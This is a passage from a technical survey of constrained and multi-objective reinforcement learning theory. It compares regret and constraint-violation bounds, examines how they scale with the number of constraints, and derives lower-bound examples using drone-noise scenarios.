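Müller and colleagues obtain strong guarantees by adding two terms to the Lagrangian. One is τ times the policy's entropy, which rewards spreading probability over several actions. The other is $\tau\|\lambda\|_2^2/2$, which discourages large multipliers.

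In the one-house depot, the number of direct flights then falls smoothly as the multiplier λ rises, instead of jumping from ten to none at λ = 1/2. The share of direct flights is $1/(1+e^{(\lambda-1/2)/\tau})$. For τ = 0.1, the solution has a multiplier of about 0.63 and an average of 2.06 direct flights, so the depot exceeds its limit by τλ, or about 0.06 units, every day. To remove this bias, τ has to shrink as the number of episodes grows.

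With $\tau = K^{-1/7}$, their strong regret and strong violation are of order $K^{13/14}$, which they write as $K^{0.93}$. The $m^{3/2}$ term in their bound also grows at this rate. Using the Slater bound to remove √m from this term also lowers its power of K, giving $mK^{6/7}$. The terms that still grow as $K^{13/14}$ contain no power of m. However, $K^{13/14}$ exceeds $K^{6/7}$ only by a factor of $K^{1/14}$, which is about 2.7 after a million episodes, so the term with m can still be larger.

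The remaining m comes from the step size, which has to shrink as 1/m because the multipliers in the box can sum to m times the cap. Applying the same cap to their sum would allow a step size without m. The Euclidean update would then leave a term of order $\sqrt m\,K^{5/7}$, which is smaller than $K^{13/14}$ up to several hundred constraints after a million episodes, if constants are equal. (This is again a derivation from their lemmas.)

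With several constraints, the number of iterations also seems to grow faster as the accuracy ε shrinks. For a known model, the method of Müller and colleagues needs on the order of $\varepsilon^{-10}$ iterations before the final policy is within ε of the optimum and violates no limit by more than ε. A closely related method by Ding and colleagues for one constraint needs $\varepsilon^{-6}$. In the proof for several constraints, the cap on each multiplier grows as 1/ε because the bound on each violation is a quantity divided by the cap.

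*Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* avoids this growth by keeping the cap fixed for any number of constraints. Its proof raises one multiplier slightly above its value at the regularised solution and leaves the others unchanged. Optimality then implies that the solution exceeds limit $i$ by at most $\tau\lambda_i$, as in the depot.

Lu and colleagues also prove guarantees for the final policy with several constraints, in discounted problems. They count policy-gradient evaluations:

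- Solving an entropy-regularised MDP almost exactly after each change of the multipliers takes about $\varepsilon^{-2}$ evaluations.
- Making a single policy update each time takes $\varepsilon^{-5}$.
- Starting the single-update method from a good initial policy reduces this to $\varepsilon^{-3.5}$.

With J policy updates per change of the multipliers and the same good start, the exponent is $2+3/2^J$, so most of the gain comes from the first few updates. The last two rates are both better than Ding and colleagues' $\varepsilon^{-6}$ for one constraint, so a guarantee for several constraints need not have a worse exponent. The comparison table gives these rates only in terms of ε, so it doesn't show how the work grows with m.

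### What tighter limits cost

A learner can also reduce violation by aiming for limits below the true ones. Write V(t) for the optimal reward after lowering all m limits by t, and λ(t) for the optimal multipliers of that tightened problem. Putting the original optimal policy into the tightened Lagrangian gives $V(t) \ge V(0) - t\sum_i\lambda_i(t)$. Putting the tightened optimal policy into the original Lagrangian gives $V(0) \ge V(t) + t\sum_i\lambda_i(0)$. Together,

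$$t\,\|\lambda(0)\|_1 \;\le\; V(0)-V(t) \;\le\; t\,\|\lambda(t)\|_1 .$$

If the same multipliers are optimal before and after the tightening, the loss is exactly t times their ℓ1 norm. The mixture argument used for inflated costs also shows that the loss is at most tH/ζ, no matter how many limits the learner tightens.

Liu and colleagues use tightening for a single constraint. Their algorithm OptPess-PrimalDual requires a margin ζ that some policy achieves, but not the policy itself. In episode k it lowers the limit by an amount of order $H^2\sqrt{S^3A/k}$, up to logarithms. Over K episodes these amounts add up to about $H^2\sqrt{S^3AK}$, which is enough to offset the estimation errors and the growth of the multiplier. The total violation then stays below a constant that doesn't depend on K, but this bound holds only for weak violation.

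The tightening reduces reward by about $H^3\sqrt{S^3AK}/\zeta$. By the inequality above, this loss would stay the same with $m$ constraints. A Euclidean update of $m$ multipliers would add a term of order $mH\sqrt K/\zeta$ to the regret. With $S = 20$, $A = 5$ and $H = 10$, this extra term is smaller than the loss from tightening until $m$ reaches about 20,000.

Strong violation needs a different schedule, because the margin has to exceed the error in each episode separately. FlexDOME, the algorithm in *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs*, combines regularisation with a margin that shrinks as $k^{-1/6}$. Its strong violation grows with $K$ only through logarithmic factors, and its strong regret is of order $K^{5/6}$.

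The regret grows as $\sqrt m\,K^{5/6}$, where m is the number of constraints. The dependence on m comes from the margin, which is proportional to the square root of a constant that bounds the estimation errors weighted by the multipliers. Each multiplier is at most 4H/ζ, so the m multipliers can sum to 4mH/ζ, which makes the constant linear in m.

The effect on violation is larger. Until the margin falls below ζ/2, the proof allows a violation of H in every episode. A margin proportional to $\sqrt m\,k^{-1/6}$ takes on the order of m³ episodes to fall that far, so the "near-constant" violation bound grows as m³.

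The constant is also very large. With S = 20, A = 5, H = 10, ζ = 2 and δ = 0.05, the published formula requires about $4\times10^{33}$ episodes for one constraint and $5\times10^{39}$ for a hundred. The bound therefore describes asymptotic behavior and is not a useful numerical estimate for a real learner. In the experiments, which use one constraint and a margin 100,000 times smaller than the theorem's, violations are close to zero.

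Capping the sum of the multipliers at 4H/ζ would remove m from this constant, which would remove the √m from the leading regret term and the m³ from the waiting time. The Euclidean update would still leave a √m in an error that decays faster, as $k^{-1/3}$.

The table compares the three multiplier methods with strong guarantees. It omits logarithms and all constants other than m. The last column gives the derived effect of capping the sum of the multipliers, where the second row also applies the Slater bound.

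| Result | Strong regret | Strong violation | Power of m left after capping the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stradi and colleagues | $m\sqrt K$ | $m\sqrt K$ | none |
| Müller and colleagues | $m^{3/2}K^{13/14}$ | $m^{3/2}K^{13/14}$ | √m, in a term of order $K^{5/7}$ |
| *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* | $\sqrt m\,K^{5/6} + m^3$ | $m^3$ | √m, in a faster-decaying error |

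### No violation in any episode

A learner that must stay within its limits from the first episode needs a safe policy to start from. Liu and colleagues assume such a policy is known in their second algorithm, OptPess-LP, again for a single constraint. The learner plays the known policy until its estimates are good enough, then uses a linear program to find the policy with the highest optimistic reward among those that look safe even at the high end of the cost estimates. With high probability it never breaks the limit, and its regret is of order $H^3\sqrt{S^3AK}/d$, where d is how far the known policy's expected cost is below the limit.

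The same approach should extend to m constraints with only a logarithmic factor, because the proof again mixes the optimal policy with a safe one, and only the worst constraint determines the weight on the safe policy.

Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, prove a result of this kind for m constraints. An adversary may change the losses (the counterpart of rewards) between episodes, while the costs keep the same distribution. The learner finds a candidate policy under optimistic costs, then computes an upper bound $w_i$ on each of its true costs. If $\beta_i$ is the known bound on the safe policy's cost, the learner plays the safe policy with probability

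$$\max_{i:\,w_i>\alpha_i} \frac{w_i-\alpha_i}{w_i-\beta_i}$$

and the candidate otherwise.

In the three-house depot, suppose the candidate plan has upper bounds of 3, 2.5 and 1 units of noise, against limits of 2. The safe all-fields plan makes no noise over the houses. The first household requires the safe plan with probability at least 1/3 and the second with probability at least 1/5, so the depot uses 1/3. The expected noise is then at most 2, 1.67 and 0.67 units. A fourth household with an upper bound of 1.5 would not change this probability. Since the rule takes a maximum over constraints, m appears only in the logarithm in the confidence widths.

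"No violation" here still allows some averaging, because the limits hold in expectation in every episode, and that expectation includes the random choice between the two policies. On a day when the depot uses the candidate plan, the first household may hear three units.

If the known policy has only a small margin, the learner has to play it most of the time and explores slowly. The full algorithm, MA-OPS, therefore begins by searching for a safer policy. It stops when it finds one whose guaranteed margin is at least half of an optimistic estimate of ζ, and uses that policy as the safe one from then on. The regret is of order

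$$\frac{H^3S\sqrt{AK}}{\zeta} + \frac{H^5S^3A}{d\,\zeta},$$

with no power of m in either term.

Zuo and Stradi also prove that any algorithm with this safety guarantee must, on some problem, have regret of at least order

$$\frac{\sqrt K}{\zeta} + \frac{1}{d\,\zeta}$$

with constant probability. The first term comes from two problems that the learner can hardly tell apart. In one of them, an attractive action has a cost exactly at the limit, and in the other its cost is about $1/\sqrt K$ above it. To be safe in the second problem, the learner has to give up reward in both.

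For the second term, two attractive actions swap their costs between the two problems, so a different one is safe in each. A learner that doesn't know which is safe can try them with a total probability of only about d/ζ per episode. Each trial provides information of order ζ², so the learner needs about 1/(dζ) episodes to find out which problem it faces. With ζ = 0.1, d = 0.001 and a million episodes, each term is 10,000, ignoring constants.

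This lower bound shows that the dependence on the two margins is inherent to the problem. Its construction has one state, one step and one constraint, so it can't show whether regret grows with m. Adding constraints can still raise the regret indirectly, because it can shrink both ζ and d, the smallest of the known policy's m margins.

### Costs that an adversary chooses

The confidence intervals behind the logarithmic bounds are no longer justified when costs can vary arbitrarily between episodes, because averages of past costs then need not predict the next ones. Adversarial losses alone don't cause this problem. In the settings of Qiu and colleagues and of Zuo and Stradi, the losses may change, but the costs still have a fixed distribution that the learner can estimate.

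With adversarial costs, even one constraint can make the usual goal impossible. Suppose a depot with ten drones must limit noise at one household to an average of two units a day over K days. In the first half, direct flights earn 1 and make one unit of noise, while field flights earn 1/2 and make none. In the second half, both routes earn 1/2, and an adversary either makes every flight silent or makes each one produce 0.2 units of noise, for a total of two units a day.

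The best fixed plan that meets the average limit sends four drones a day over the house in the quiet case and two in the noisy case. The operator has to choose before knowing which case will follow. Sending three drones loses K/4 in reward in the quiet case, or produces a total excess of K/2 in the noisy case. Any other number increases the loss or the excess, and both grow linearly with K.

Researchers can avoid this by changing the benchmark. They can compare the learner only with policies that satisfy the constraints in every episode. In the example, that leaves two direct flights as the best plan in both cases. They can also accept a fraction of the benchmark's reward, as in the knapsack results.

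*Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* lists strong regret and strong violation of order √K for OMDPD, an algorithm by Zhu and colleagues for adversarial constraints. These rates show only the dependence on K.

The price update need not add a power of m in this setting. The multiplicative-weights bound of order $RH\sqrt{K\ln m}$ on the price-setter's regret holds for any sequence of excesses between −H and H, even one chosen by an adversary. The bound requires the excess on every constraint to be available to the learner after each episode. It also covers only the prices, so a full guarantee needs a policy learner that can handle changing costs and a benchmark that the learner can match.

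## Which lower bounds grow with the number of constraints?

A brief literature search found no published lower bound for CMDPs that grows with m, although one may exist. If one constraint is copied m times, the summed violation trivially grows with m. The lower bounds the search found are for a single constraint. Vaswani and colleagues prove one for learners with a simulator. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* extends it to learners that have to explore. The extension holds because a simulator can generate ordinary episodes, so any exploring learner that beat the bound would also beat it with a simulator. Wei and colleagues prove a lower bound for long-run average rewards by combining two families of hard problems, one for the bias span and one for the transient time.

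These bounds still hold for larger m, since one can always add constraints that have no effect, but they don't grow with m. HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues, in *Learning with Safety Constraints* (2020), call the logarithmic growth of sample complexity with the number of constraints a "general principle", but this describes their upper bounds and doesn't establish whether even logarithmic growth is necessary. The closest published answers come from a related problem, in which the learner needs a good policy for each of m rewards.

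### Many tasks with unknown rewards

Zhang and colleagues study a multi-task problem in which the learner sees sampled rewards for its m tasks only after it has finished exploring. They prove that finding a policy within ε of the optimum for every task takes at least on the order of $SAH^2\log m/\varepsilon^2$ episodes.

In the hard instance, the next state is uniformly random regardless of the learner's actions. The learner knows this but doesn't know the rewards, so the MDP splits into SH separate bandit problems with A arms each. In each bandit, the first arm gives a reward with probability slightly above 1/2. The others do so with probability exactly 1/2, except that one of them may have a higher probability than the first arm. These probabilities differ by order ε/H because losses add up over H steps.

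The log m factor comes from requiring all m tasks to succeed at once. The learner chooses its data without seeing rewards, so once the number of pulls of each arm is fixed, the tasks succeed or fail independently. If each fails with probability q, they all succeed with probability $(1-q)^m$, and keeping the total failure probability near δ requires q to be about δ/m. A single bandit with failure probability q needs on the order of $A\ln(1/q)/\Delta^2$ pulls, where Δ is the difference in mean reward between arms. Setting q to δ/m makes this $A\ln(m/\delta)/\Delta^2$. The union bound is therefore almost exact for independent tasks, and the logarithm it adds to the upper bound is necessary.

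A second example in the appendix shows that no fixed amount of data is enough for every m. The first arm gives an average reward of 0.1 in every task. The second arm always gives 0 in one task, and in the others it gives 1 or 0 on a fair coin toss. After n pulls of the second arm, each coin task has produced only zeros with probability $2^{-n}$. With about $0.69 \cdot 2^n$ tasks, the chance that at least one coin task has produced only zeros is at least one half. The learner can't distinguish that task from the one that always gives 0, and any policy it picks loses at least 0.08 on one of them. For n = 20, about 727,000 tasks are enough.

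### Many tasks with known rewards

Chen and Zhang tell the learner all m reward functions before it explores, so only the transitions are unknown. Their lower bound is of order

$$\frac{SAH^3}{\varepsilon^2}\,\min\{S,\ \log m\}$$

episodes. The rewards themselves hold no secrets here, so the hard instance hides information in the transitions:

- The learner waits in a starting state for as long as it likes, then walks down a binary tree to a leaf.
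- At the leaf, each action leads to one of many final states with nearly equal probabilities. A hidden pattern of plus and minus signs raises some of these probabilities and lowers others by a fraction of 96ε/H.
- Each combination of leaf, action and arrival time has its own pattern, one of L possibilities. This gives on the order of SAH patterns, because the same leaf can hide a different pattern at each time.
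- Each reward function pays the learner for arriving at one particular leaf at one particular time. It then pays at the final states in such a way that the better of two actions depends on their patterns.

A policy that misses its appointment loses at least 1/2 in reward, so near-optimal policies must keep it. Every pattern can then be recovered from their choices at the leaves. The patterns contain about SAH·ln L units of information in total, and each episode visits only one leaf and supplies at most $(96\varepsilon/H)^2$ units. Dividing the total by the amount per episode gives the factor $SAH^3\ln L/\varepsilon^2$. The construction needs at most $SHA^2L^2$ reward functions, so ln L is of order log m once m is large enough.

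For weighted averages of m known rewards, the lower bound has the same factor as Wang's upper bound and matches it up to other logarithmic factors. In Wang's construction, each action sends the learner to one of d outcomes with probability 1/H and otherwise leaves it where it is. One action in each pair makes the outcomes equally likely, while the other shifts their probabilities according to a hidden sign pattern.

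Wang then adds one reward function for each subset of the outcomes, which equals 1 on the outcomes in the subset and 0 elsewhere. Two candidate patterns can be told apart with the reward for the subset where the first has a plus and the second a minus. With this reward, the tilted action is better than the uniform one if the first pattern is correct and worse if the second is. The difference in value is at least 8ε, so an ε-optimal policy must reveal which pattern is correct. Further rewards, on the order of log A of them, single out the pair of actions being tested. There are $2^d$ subsets and each pattern contains an amount of information proportional to d, so m rewards can increase the lower bound by a factor of about log m.

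Both results describe growth for very large m. With the constants in Chen and Zhang's proof, the construction needs at least about 18,000 states. In Wang's proof, the subset construction applies only when log(em) and S are both at least 512, so m must exceed $10^{221}$. Otherwise, the proof uses a bound for a single reward and absorbs the missing factor into the constant. Better constants would presumably lower these thresholds, but neither proof is evidence that a hundred known rewards are harder to handle than one.

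### Why known rewards stop adding difficulty

When the rewards are known, sufficiently accurate estimates of the transition probabilities work for every reward function, so adding more rewards doesn't require the learner to learn anything new. In the two constructions, the number of sufficiently different sign patterns on d outcomes is at most exponential in d, and d can't exceed S. The lower bounds therefore grow with log m only until log m reaches about S, after which S replaces it. With 20 states, log m reaches 20 at about 485 million rewards.

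When the rewards are unknown, each new task adds another chance of misleading data. An instance from Zhang and colleagues shows that even knowing the transitions perfectly doesn't help, so their comparison table lists the sample complexity as infinite when the number of tasks is unbounded.

The number of objectives can also be a poor measure of difficulty. Zhang, Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Using Routed Ensembles and Trajectory Attribution*, prove a lower bound of order $H\sqrt{(1+\Gamma)T}$ on regret over T episodes. The optimal policies are mixtures of a set of basis policies, and Γ measures how much the basis policies' visit distributions differ. Γ is zero for any m if one policy is optimal for every weighting of the objectives, and it is one less than the number of basis policies if their visits don't overlap.

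### A linear lower bound that fails

One published lower bound is linear in the number of objectives. Wu, Braverman and Yang (2020), in *Accommodating Picky Customers*, consider a learner that explores first and then has to serve any customer, where each customer weights m known objectives differently. They state that this requires at least on the order of

$$\frac{\min\{m,S\}\,SAH^2}{\varepsilon^2}$$

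episodes, and they derive a regret lower bound of order $\sqrt{\min\{m,S\}\,H^2SAK}$ from it. If these were correct, serving all weightings would be far harder than the logarithmic results suggest.

Wang objects, in a note to a comparison table, that a key lemma in the proof fails when the weights have unit ℓ1 norm. The appendix of Wu and colleagues does define the weights $w_i$ that way. In the lemma's instance, each action a leads to outcome i with a probability $p(i \mid a)$ that differs from 1/m by at most ε/m, and objective i pays 1 at outcome i only. The value of an action is therefore $\sum_i p(i \mid a)\,w_i$, and

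$$\Big|\sum_{i=1}^m \Big(p(i\mid a)-\frac1m\Big)w_i\Big| \;\le\; \frac{\varepsilon}{m}\sum_{i=1}^m |w_i| \;=\; \frac{\varepsilon}{m}.$$

Any two actions then differ in value by at most 2ε/m. The lemma requires policies accurate to within ε/12, so with 24 or more objectives every action is accurate enough. The objection is correct, because a learner can succeed without collecting any data, whereas the lemma implies that it needs on the order of $mA/\varepsilon^2$ episodes.

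The mistake arises because Wu and colleagues take the lemma from earlier work by Chi Jin and colleagues, where the reward at each outcome can be any number between 0 and 1. They argue that weighted objectives can reproduce every such reward. This is true if each weight can separately be anything from 0 to 1, but then the weights can sum to as much as m. With those weights, the lemma holds, and so does the linear growth in its instance.

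The difference is the same as that between a box and an ℓ1 ball of multipliers. If the weights lie in a box, d objectives can produce the reward for every subset of d outcomes. Weighted averages can't do this, so Wang has to include each of the $2^d$ subset rewards as a separate objective, and the factor of d becomes a factor of log m.

The lower bound itself, not only its proof, fails for weighted averages. This follows from combining two results, which neither paper does. Wang's cover replaces all weighted averages with a finite list of rewards, and the logarithm of the list's length is of order $H^2\log m/\varepsilon^2$, up to other logarithms. Chen and Zhang's algorithm can find a good policy for every reward on a known list. Applying it to Wang's list takes on the order of $SAH^5\log m/\varepsilon^4$ episodes, which is less than the lower bound when $m$ and $S$ are both much larger than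 $H^3/\varepsilon^2$.

Wu and colleagues found an error in Zhang and colleagues' proof of their upper bound. The proof applies a concentration inequality to value functions of policies that depend on the same data. Fixing the proof with a covering argument adds a factor of S to the bound but leaves m inside the logarithm. The error doesn't affect the lower bound for unknown rewards.

### From m policies to one

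None of these lower bounds transfers automatically to CMDPs. Chen and Zhang and Wang both prove theirs by recovering hidden patterns from the learner's policies, with one test per reward. A CMDP learner returns a single policy, which makes only one choice (possibly a random one) in each situation and so can't provide enough information for all those tests. Wu and colleagues also note that a CMDP has one known objective to optimise, whereas their learner has to be ready for any weighting.

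But a single policy in a CMDP has to satisfy all m limits at once. This suggests a different kind of hard instance, in which the learner has to find out whether any of the m costs is too high. The rest of this section is a derivation, not a published result.

### One noisy household among many

Suppose a depot near m households can make at most one flight a day. A flight earns 1 and wakes each household independently with some probability. Not flying earns 0 and wakes nobody. Each household may be woken on at most half of days on average. The problem has one state, one step and two actions, so a policy is the probability x of flying. The slack is 1/2 for every m, because never flying wakes nobody.

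In the harmless case, a flight wakes every household with probability 1/2, and the best policy is x = 1. In the other cases, one household is a light sleeper and wakes with probability 1/2 + ε. The policy then has to satisfy x(1/2 + ε) ≤ 1/2, which means

$$x \le \frac{1}{1+2\varepsilon}.$$

For ε below 1/2, this upper limit is less than 1 − ε. A policy that is within ε of the optimum in the harmless case therefore breaks a limit if there is a light sleeper. Under strict feasibility, the learner has to find out whether there is one. (Under relaxed feasibility, the same argument works with a light sleeper at 1/2 + 2ε and ε below 1/4, which changes only the constant.)

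Suppose the learner sees which households wake after each of n flights. Let $L_j$ be the likelihood of its data if household j is the light sleeper, divided by the likelihood in the harmless case. Each flight multiplies $L_j$ by 1 + 2ε if household j wakes and by 1 − 2ε if it doesn't. In the harmless case $L_j$ has mean 1, and

$$\mathbb E[L_j^2] = \left(\frac{(1+2\varepsilon)^2+(1-2\varepsilon)^2}{2}\right)^n = (1+4\varepsilon^2)^n .$$

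If the light sleeper is equally likely to be any household, the relevant ratio is the average $L = \frac1m\sum_j L_j$. The households wake independently, so $\mathbb E[L_iL_j] = 1$ for i ≠ j, and only the m squared terms contribute to the variance:

$$\text{Var}(L) = \frac{(1+4\varepsilon^2)^n-1}{m} \le \frac{e^{4\varepsilon^2 n}-1}{m}.$$

The probabilities that the two situations give to any event differ by at most half the square root of this variance. The variance is at most 1, and the difference therefore at most 1/2, as long as

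$$n \le \frac{\ln(m+1)}{4\varepsilon^2}.$$

With that many flights or fewer, every learner fails with probability at least 1/4 in at least one case. Among many ordinary households, a few will wake unusually often by chance, so a single light sleeper doesn't stand out from them.

For this family of problems, a number of flights logarithmic in m is also sufficient. The learner can average each household's record and look for an average above 1/2 + ε/2. By Hoeffding's inequality and a union bound, this fails with probability at most δ after $2\ln(m/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$ flights. The logarithmic dependence on m is therefore a property of the problem, and the number of states S doesn't cap it, since the example has only one state.

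The same calculation gives a lower bound for regret and violation. Over K days, choose ε so that $K = \ln(m+1)/(4\varepsilon^2)$. If the depot flies so rarely that its total flying probability is below K(1 − ε/2), it loses more than Kε/2 in reward in the harmless case. If it flies more, the light sleeper's total excess is at least Kε/2. So for K ≥ ln(m+1), every learner has, in some case and with probability at least 1/4, either a regret or a maximum violation of at least

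$$\frac{K\varepsilon}{2} = \frac14\sqrt{K\ln(m+1)}.$$

This lower bound holds even for the weak measures. It depends on K and m in the same way as the $\sqrt{K\ln m}$ term that multiplicative weights adds to the bounds for multiplier methods, so a better price update can't in general remove that term's dependence on m.

### The same example with known costs

The logarithm can remain even when the costs are known. Suppose the wind direction determines which households hear the drone, and the depot knows who hears it under each wind but not how often each wind blows. With four winds and three households, the first household might hear the drone under winds 1 and 3, the second under winds 1 and 2, and the third under winds 1 and 4. If all winds are equally likely, each household hears half the flights. If winds 1 and 3 each have probability (1 + 2ε)/4 and the other two each have probability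 (1 − 2ε)/4, the first household hears a fraction 1/2 + ε of the flights and the others still hear exactly half.

Such arrangements exist for m households and m + 1 winds whenever m + 1 is a power of two. The variance formula is unchanged, so the depot again needs more than $\ln(m+1)/(4\varepsilon^2)$ flights. The $\ln(m+1)$ factor comes from the number of households, because with a single household the argument gives only $\ln 2/(4\varepsilon^2)$, however many winds there are. But the winds are states, so m can't exceed S in this construction, whereas with unknown costs one state was enough for any m.

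### One microphone for the whole street

Now suppose the costs are unknown and the depot can observe only one household per flight, which it may choose based on all earlier observations. In the harmless case, n flights produce n readings, so some household i gets at most n/m of them on average.

Only the readings from household i help to tell whether it is the light sleeper. Relative entropy, the average logarithm of the likelihood ratio, measures how much they help. For ε up to 1/4, one reading contributes at most 2.5ε², so the total is at most 2.5ε²n/m. By Pinsker's inequality, the probabilities of any event in the two cases differ by at most the square root of half this total, which stays at or below 1/2 as long as

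$$n \le \frac{m}{5\varepsilon^2}.$$

The learner therefore needs on the order of $m/\varepsilon^2$ flights. Visiting the households in turn and averaging each household's record takes $2m\ln(m/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$ flights, so choosing households more cleverly can reduce the number of flights by at most a logarithmic factor and a constant factor.

The next table uses ε = 0.05 and a failure probability of 1/4.

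| Households | All observed: flights needed, at least | All observed: enough | One observed per flight: flights needed, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 240 | 2,951 | 800 |
| 100 | 462 | 4,793 | 8,000 |
| 1,000 | 691 | 6,635 | 80,000 |

With a thousand households, even the lower bound for one microphone is about twelve times what is enough with a microphone at every house. No better algorithm or proof can remove the polynomial dependence here.

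For regret and violation, the same steps give a lower bound of $\frac12\sqrt{mK/5}$ when K is at least 3.2m. Over 10,000 days with 100 households, the bound is about 224, compared with about 54 when the depot observes every household. A factor of √m is therefore unavoidable under this kind of partial observation, although the Euclidean price update adds it unnecessarily under full observation.

Between the two extremes, n flights with b microphones produce bn readings, so the lower bound is $m/(5b\varepsilon^2)$ flights. On a street of 100 houses, using ten microphones instead of one reduces the bound from 8,000 flights to 800.
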